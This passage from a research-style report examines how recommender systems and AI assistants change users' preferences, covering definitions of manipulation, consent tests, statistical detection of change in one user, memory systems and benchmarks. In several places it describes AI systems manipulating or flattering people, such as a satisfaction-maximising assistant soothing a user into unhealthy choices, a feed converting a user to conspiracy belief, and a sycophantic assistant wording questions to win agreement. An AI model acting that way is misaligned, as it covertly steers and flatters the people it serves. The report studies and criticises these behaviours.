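These results are compatible, because training on preferences can amplify a tendency that a model already has. But sycophancy alone is not evidence that training rewarded a model for changing people's preferences, since the model may have learned to flatter from its training examples.

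### Proposed marks of manipulation

Whether a system that influences people is also manipulating them depends on the definition. Carroll and colleagues (2023) identify four marks in earlier definitions, and a fifth often appears alongside them:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person raises the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how the influence will serve some goal.
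- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
- **Bypassed reasoning:** the influence works without giving the person reasons to weigh.

Definitions of manipulation combine these marks differently. The philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, define it as intentional, covert influence on people that works by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Their definition does not require harm. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition requires neither harm nor a weakness to exploit.

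Three cases show that the marks of manipulation do not always occur together: a tutor who instils a love of music in a pupil, an advertisement, and a feed that changes people's tastes although nobody designed it to persuade.

| Mark | Music tutor | Advertisement | Undesigned feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Yes, since keen pupils keep paying | Yes | Depends on the training |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Not the designers', and the system's is unclear |
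| Covertness | Little | Little if labelled, more if hidden in advice | Usually high |
| Harm | Usually none | Depends on the product | Depends on the change |
| Bypassed reasoning | Partly, since the love grows through practice | Often | Often |

The tutor shows that incentive and intent are not enough to make a system manipulative. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, since its purpose is to change what students believe. Bypassing reasoning is not enough either, because the tutor works partly through habit and pleasure. A graphic warning about smoking is another example, as it may frighten people without telling them anything new.

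Whether the advertisement is manipulative depends more on how covert it is. People who see a labelled advertisement know that someone wants their money, even if they don't notice how the music or the actors affect them. An advertisement inside a chat assistant's advice is harder to recognise. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) notes that an answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer the user towards a sponsor's product. The paper treats shaping what users will want in future as a separate and deeper level of influence.

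Covertness is a useful warning sign of manipulation but a doubtful requirement for it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that someone who gives in to a guilt trip may see exactly what is happening. Carroll and colleagues would use "coercion" for influence that a person notices but does not accept. That word fits a threat better than a guilt trip, because someone being guilt-tripped still has other acceptable options.

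The feed is the hardest case. Under Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, it is manipulative only if someone or something intends the influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's idea of exploitation suggests testing for intent by asking whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations could not change users' preferences. Researchers can run that comparison in a simulation by switching off the effect, but a company cannot switch it off in real people.

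Lawyers have other ways to establish intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing intent to a system based on its designers' aims, the product's purpose or the foreseeable effects. If foreseeable effects are the basis, a company that keeps its feed running after learning from a holdout that it is changing users' preferences has a weaker excuse than one that could not have known.

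Harm seems to matter most in practice, but identifying it requires comparing the outcome with what would otherwise have happened, which raises the same problem of choosing a baseline as induced change does. It also requires judging which outcomes are bad. *Manipulation and the AI Act* counts an evening of unwanted scrolling as a small harm that can add up to years of lost time, but a user who thinks those evenings were well spent would disagree.

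### Asking the earlier self and the later self

A platform can avoid deciding for people by asking them. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that it could ask users how much time they would like to spend on the platform next month and, after a change, whether they approve of the change.

If a user approves of how their preferences have changed, that is weak evidence on its own that the system didn't manipulate them, because its influence may have produced the approval. For example, once Bob has become a believer, he approves of the videos that made him one. The more thoroughly a system changes people, the more likely they would be to approve of the change.

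Requiring the earlier self's approval avoids that problem but gives earlier preferences too much authority. A child who starts piano lessons only because her parents insist may be grateful for them at twenty. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or break the promise she asked for. They also imagine an assistant that is trained to maximise Alice's satisfaction and soothes her worries about health until she is content with fast food. She is then truly satisfied, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

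Requiring both selves to approve is safer. This rule allows music lessons for an adult who signs up for them and is glad of the result, and it rules out Bob's videos. But it also rules out the reluctant child's lessons, and both selves can approve because neither knows all the relevant facts. Suppose a reader asks the news app to broaden her interests and is delighted to develop a passion for watches, but never learns that a watchmaker paid for the articles. If she would withdraw her approval once she found out, her earlier approval does not settle whether the app manipulated her.

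The test could require informed approval, but someone would then have to decide which information matters. Platforms are poorly placed to decide this, because they may profit from changes that their users would reject. Scholars including Paul and Sunstein, Pettigrew, and Ammann have worked on how to judge choices that change the person making them, but the question remains open.

### Why the same numbers can describe help and harm

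Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a second example with the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. After exercising, she has more energy and scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. A nudge gives her energy, and leaving her alone makes her tired again.

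Many people who would object to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist would want the trainer to nudge Diana, or would at least find her case debatable. But any rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action must treat the two cases the same way. A system that maximizes real-time reward nudges Diana and converts Bob, while one that maximizes initial reward does neither.

The model omits facts that distinguish the two cases. The videos are false, exercise is healthy, and Diana may have chosen to have a trainer. Adding these facts would let a rule separate the cases, but they do not come from the record of what Bob and Diana prefer. Someone has to decide that truth, health and consent matter, and how much each should count when they conflict. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such a rule in advance for every situation that will arise with a general assistant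 or a social media feed.

The same limit applies to measurements of real users. In the news app's experiment, the ranked feed weakened readers' taste for long articles by six percentage points compared with showing random articles. The figure would be the same whether the feed had drawn readers towards gossip or towards concise reporting that they were glad to discover. A larger holdout would make the estimate more precise but would not show which had happened.

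*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting influence without first judging whether it is manipulative. Developers would compare how preferences develop under a new policy and under a baseline, then cap both the total difference and the largest change in any one step. They would still have to choose the baseline and the caps. A cap would slow Diana's progress as much as Bob's conversion, but it would give people more time to notice a change and object before it goes far.

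## Detecting change in a single user

A limit on how much a system may change its users protects an individual only if someone can measure change in that individual. This is hard because a single user gives few responses, and no identical user can be kept off the system for comparison.

### How much data one person has to supply

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a reader's click rate on long articles has fallen from 60% to 45%. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the number of responses needed in each period is:

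n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The result is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170 responses in each period. A reader who sees ten long articles a week needs 17 weeks before the change and another 17 after it, while an app with 10,000 readers could collect as many responses in an hour. Detecting a drop from 60% to 20% would take about 20 responses in each period, while detecting a drop to 55% would take about 1,530.

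The responses must also be comparable. If only a third of the showings involve the same device, a similar position and similar competing items, each 17-week period must be extended to about a year to collect enough responses. The responses should also be independent, because six articles opened on one election night provide less information than six opened on different days.

Testing every reader separately also produces many false alarms when few readers have changed. Suppose an app tests a million readers, of whom 2% have changed. It detects 16,000 of the 20,000 real changes but also raises 49,000 false alarms, so three quarters of its alarms are wrong. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% leaves only 980 false alarms, but the test then needs about 370 responses from each reader per period.

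### Short and long windows

An analyst who cannot wait 17 weeks can compare shorter windows. The table assumes ten long articles a week and a sudden fall from 60% to 45%. The chance of detection is for comparing one full window before the fall with one full window after it.

| Window | Responses | Margin of error after the fall | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20 | ±22 points | 16% |
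| 8 weeks | 80 | ±11 points | 48% |
| 17 weeks | 170 | ±7 points | 80% |

Two weeks after a change, the two-week window contains only new behaviour, but chance dominates its average. The 17-week window is steadier but can miss a short episode entirely. If the reader tires of long articles for four weeks and then recovers, her 17-week average falls only to about 56%. No single window length suits both a passing mood and a slow change of taste, so an analyst may want to run two at once.

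### Methods for following one person

A simple alternative to a fixed window is to update the estimate after each response, for example by taking 95% of the old estimate plus 5% of the latest result. After a sudden change, this estimate moves halfway to the new rate in about 14 responses, but chance alone makes it vary by about eight points. More elaborate models give each user several parameters that vary over time. Koren's Netflix model, for instance, lets a customer's ratings drift gradually and also shift for a single day. Unless such a model includes the options offered, a run of dull articles will register as a change in the reader.

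A change-point test looks for the moment when a rate changed. To detect a fall from 60% to 45% in the share of articles a reader opens, the analyst keeps a running total, adding 0.318 for each article the reader ignores and subtracting 0.288 for each one she opens. Each change to the total is the logarithm of the response's probability at the lower rate divided by its probability at the higher rate. The total never goes below zero, and the test raises an alarm when it reaches 4.6. On average, the test detects the fall after about 85 responses and raises a false alarm about once every 2,800. It needs fewer responses than a comparison of two periods because the analyst specifies both rates in advance.

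In *Adapting to User Preference Changes in Interactive Recommendation*, Hariri, Mobasher and Burke combined change detection with a bandit, an algorithm that balances trying new items against repeating successful ones. Their recommender monitors one user's feedback for sudden shifts and, when it detects one, relies on the most recent preferences. They count interests that depend on the user's current situation as preferences, so a detected shift may mean only that the user's circumstances have changed.

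These methods all learn from items that the system chose for the user. Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, reduce that problem by giving everyone the same test, much like the news app's probe:

1. Show all users the same random items, and group together those who gave mostly the same answers.
2. Most of the time, recommend what others in the user's group liked.
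3. At random moments, test everyone again with new random items and form new groups.
4. Match each new group to the old group that contains at least half of its members, and flag anyone who has moved between groups.
5. Leave flagged users out of the group recommendations until the next batch, when the whole procedure starts again.

If a trend changes everyone's answers in the same way, the groups may stay intact and the method may flag nobody. The theory also assumes that users fall into a limited number of clearly different types and that the designer knows roughly how many changes to expect.

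The theoretical guarantee requires a very long test. With 1,000 users and an error tolerance of 5%, the formula gives about 570 random items, even if answers are perfectly consistent and the types differ as much as possible. If people like only 60% of the items that suit them and 40% of those that don't, the test requires 625 times as many.

The experiment by Huleihel and colleagues used ten test items and left out the step that flags individuals, so it tested restarting rather than detection. They simulated 247 film viewers whose tastes changed every 100 rounds. Over 600 rounds, restarting every 100 rounds gave an average score (likes minus dislikes) of 326, restarting every 50 gave 317, and never restarting gave 137. But restarting also helped when tastes stayed fixed and the test was short, because a bad initial grouping then lasted for only one batch. Better results after a restart therefore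 don't establish that users' tastes had changed.

In 2014, researchers at Microsoft's search engine Bing used a different signal, the words that people add to a query when the first results disappoint them. *Modelling and Detecting Changes in User Satisfaction*, by Kiseleva, Crestan and colleagues, compared how often people added each word in one month with how often they added it in the following two weeks. The method raised an alarm when the difference was large enough. For example, after Beyoncé released a song called "Flawless", many people who searched for that word began adding her name. The method assumes that the results page stays the same while people's needs change.

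Human judges agreed with 98% of the alarms when 1,000 to 1,300 people had added the word, but with only 66% when fewer than 100 had. These figures don't measure how many changes the method missed. The method works on one query across many users, and its published formula shows why it would fail for one user. For a word that people add about 10% of the time, the alarm threshold is about three percentage points with 1,000 searches in each window, but 57 points with ten.

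Causal models are meant to get more from a short history by learning patterns across users. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) split each person's history into periods with equal numbers of interactions. From each period, a neural network infers hidden factors, such as a pregnancy, and uses them to update the preferences it inferred for the previous period. The model limits which preferences can affect which items, so a new interest in toys need not change its predictions about seafood.

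The model assumes that preferences are stable within a period, and using more periods makes that assumption safer but leaves less data in each. One dataset, of electronics purchases, has about 17 interactions per person, 80% of them used for training. Dividing the training interactions into six periods, the most that the researchers tried, leaves two or three in each. The researchers suggest training with few periods and using more when making recommendations. On that dataset, the model placed 6.5% of people's later choices among its top ten recommendations, compared with 5.1% for the best rival. It predicts better, but it has no variable for what the service showed people, so a promotion of baby products could look like a change in the customers.

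### Assistants that remember

A chat assistant has richer evidence than clicks because people explain themselves. If a user who once asked for vegetarian recipes now asks how to cook a steak, her preferences may have changed, or she may be cooking for a guest or joking. Someone else may also be using the account.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, express the general problem as a belief that an assistant updates with each message. It first allows for the chance that the user has changed since the last message, then weighs how likely the new message is under each possible preference. Suppose that, before the request, there is a 10% chance that she now eats meat. A meat-eater asks about steak in 20% of conversations about food, and a vegetarian in 2%, for a guest or some other reason. After one request, the chance that she eats meat is:

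(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 53%

A second request would raise it to 92% if the two were independent. But a guest who stays for a week could explain both.

Many memory systems store a sentence such as "likes vegetarian food" and either overwrite it or leave it beside a contradictory one. HabitusMem instead records the claim, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and whether it is still active. If a vegetarian user orders steak, the system can treat it as a choice for one dinner and keep the vegetarian preference active. If she changes her mind, the system keeps the old record but marks it as superseded. *TransMem* (2026) similarly stores each change as a separate record. Lu and colleagues report the best results among memory systems on two benchmarks. However, they checked the format of their training records but not the facts, so a correctly formatted record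 can still be wrong.

Benchmarks test assistants on histories in which the researchers decided when each preference changed. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one, PersonaMem, with more than 180 simulated histories. A model has to pick the reply that suits the user's current situation from four options. The best models scored 52% overall. Models could often recount a change without acting on it. Across 15 models, average accuracy was 62% on questions about how a preference had changed, but only 43% on recommendations that had to fit the current preference.

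The next version, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), made most preferences implicit, so that a user might reveal a favourite food while asking for help with an email. Models were right about 40.1% of unchanged preferences and 35.4% of changed ones, a small gap given how much the results varied. They did much worse at telling other people's preferences from the user's own, with 17.5% accuracy. This suggests that other people's preferences, such as a guest's wish for steak, are a bigger problem for an assistant than changes in the user's own.

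*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) reports that newer models do better, although its tests differ from the earlier version's. On questions about changed preferences, scores ranged from 57% to 80%. The best system, GPT-5.5 with its own running summary of the user, still relied on an outdated preference in about 26% of its answers. When the same model instead retrieved stored facts that resembled the question, it relied on one in 51%. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes the same weakness in retrieval by similarity, which has no way to demote old entries.

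The questions in PersonaMem-v3 mainly concern short-lived interests that should have lapsed, such as planning a cruise. Its histories come from real social media activity, in which 13% of sustained interests faded and 8% emerged over 30 days. But to protect privacy, the underlying dataset draws each artificial user from a pool of about ten people with similar interests, so the percentages cannot measure how often one person's interests change.

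*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. Its simulated users mention a life event that has changed a preference but do not state the new preference at that point. For example, one user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct advice. The best of 25 models chose the right reply from five options 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers deliberately made the test harder by keeping only questions that five models had got wrong without the history. When models erred, they chose the outdated preference more often than the other wrong answers.

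Some of these errors may be reasonable. To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. They counted a change when two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. By that measure, only 17.5% of events changed people's preferences, and rating noise could account for some of those changes. An assistant that learns only that its user has a new job therefore has good reason to keep assuming the user's preferences are the same. But the rarity of change can't explain all the errors, since the pattern also held when users had expressed their current preference within the previous two weeks.

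A benchmark can also reward the opposite mistake, which is treating a one-time choice as a change in preference. In one part of *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), the correct answer always follows the newer preference. An assistant that applied this rule everywhere would recommend steak to a vegetarian who had once cooked it for a guest.

### Training that discounts old comparisons

Developers can also make the model less dependent on old preferences. In ordinary preference training, a model learns to favour whichever of two answers people chose, and a choice from two years ago counts as much as one from last week. In 2024, Son and colleagues proposed giving each choice a weight that shrinks with its age. If the weight falls by 10% a month, a choice made in January counts for 59% of its original weight in June and 8% after two years.

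Discounting is a gradual version of the short and long windows. With ten new comparisons a month, a 10% monthly discount gives estimates about as precise as those from 190 equally weighted comparisons. With a 50% discount, the estimates adapt much faster but are only about as precise as those from 30, which is too few to learn much about one person. Developers therefore have to pool many people's comparisons or accept a slow response.

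Discounting by age treats older comparisons as less relevant, whatever the reason. It does not detect a change or identify its cause. If a campaign of false ratings began last week, those ratings would get the most weight. A single discount rate also fits some preferences poorly, because a user's taste in films may change within a year while her dislike of long answers lasts for decades. A system can treat the two differently if it stores each preference in a memory record with its own scope and status.

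### Asking instead of inferring

Asking the user can resolve in seconds a doubt that might remain after 170 clicks. Asking works best when the doubt is about a fact the user knows, such as whether the steak is for her or a guest. Stating the change outright also helps the assistant, though even a complete statement may not be enough. In HorizonBench, adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 points, while removing all the irrelevant conversations did not help. These models mainly had trouble working out the new preference, which the user can state.

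Whether to ask the user about a possible change depends on how bad a mistake would be. The assistant can answer the steak request without asking, since she has said what she wants to cook. Its uncertainty matters next week, when she asks for dinner ideas. Suppose unsuitable recipes would waste five minutes and a question would take 20 seconds. With a 53% chance that she now eats meat, the assistant's best guess has a 47% chance of being wrong and would waste 141 seconds on average, so it should ask. After a second independent request, the expected waste falls to about 25 seconds, and asking is barely worthwhile. If the old preference were a nut allergy, the assistant should ask however unlikely a mistake seemed.

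People tire of frequent questions and may stop reading them or pick any answer to get past them. Assistants also vary in how well they judge when to interrupt. PersonaMem-v3 includes moments when an assistant has no good reason to contact the user, and the systems tested stayed silent at 43% to 89% of these moments. An assistant can avoid some interruptions by saving its question until the user next asks for something that depends on the answer.

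The wording of a question can affect the answer. Suppose 60% of users still prefer vegetarian recipes, and one user in five agrees with whatever the assistant suggests. If the assistant asks "Do you still want vegetarian recipes?", 68% will say yes. If it asks "Would you like meat recipes now?", 52% will say yes, which implies that only 48% still prefer vegetarian ones. The two estimates differ by 20 points even though the users' preferences are the same. A sycophantic assistant might learn to ask whichever question its user will enjoy agreeing with.

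A service can ask "Who is the steak for, and should I remember it?", which suggests no preferred answer and separates tonight's meal from a lasting change. To compare January with June, it should use the same wording both times so that any bias is more likely to cancel out. It should also let users say they don't know. Someone who has eaten meat twice in a year may not have decided what she prefers, and a forced choice could record a settled preference before she has one.
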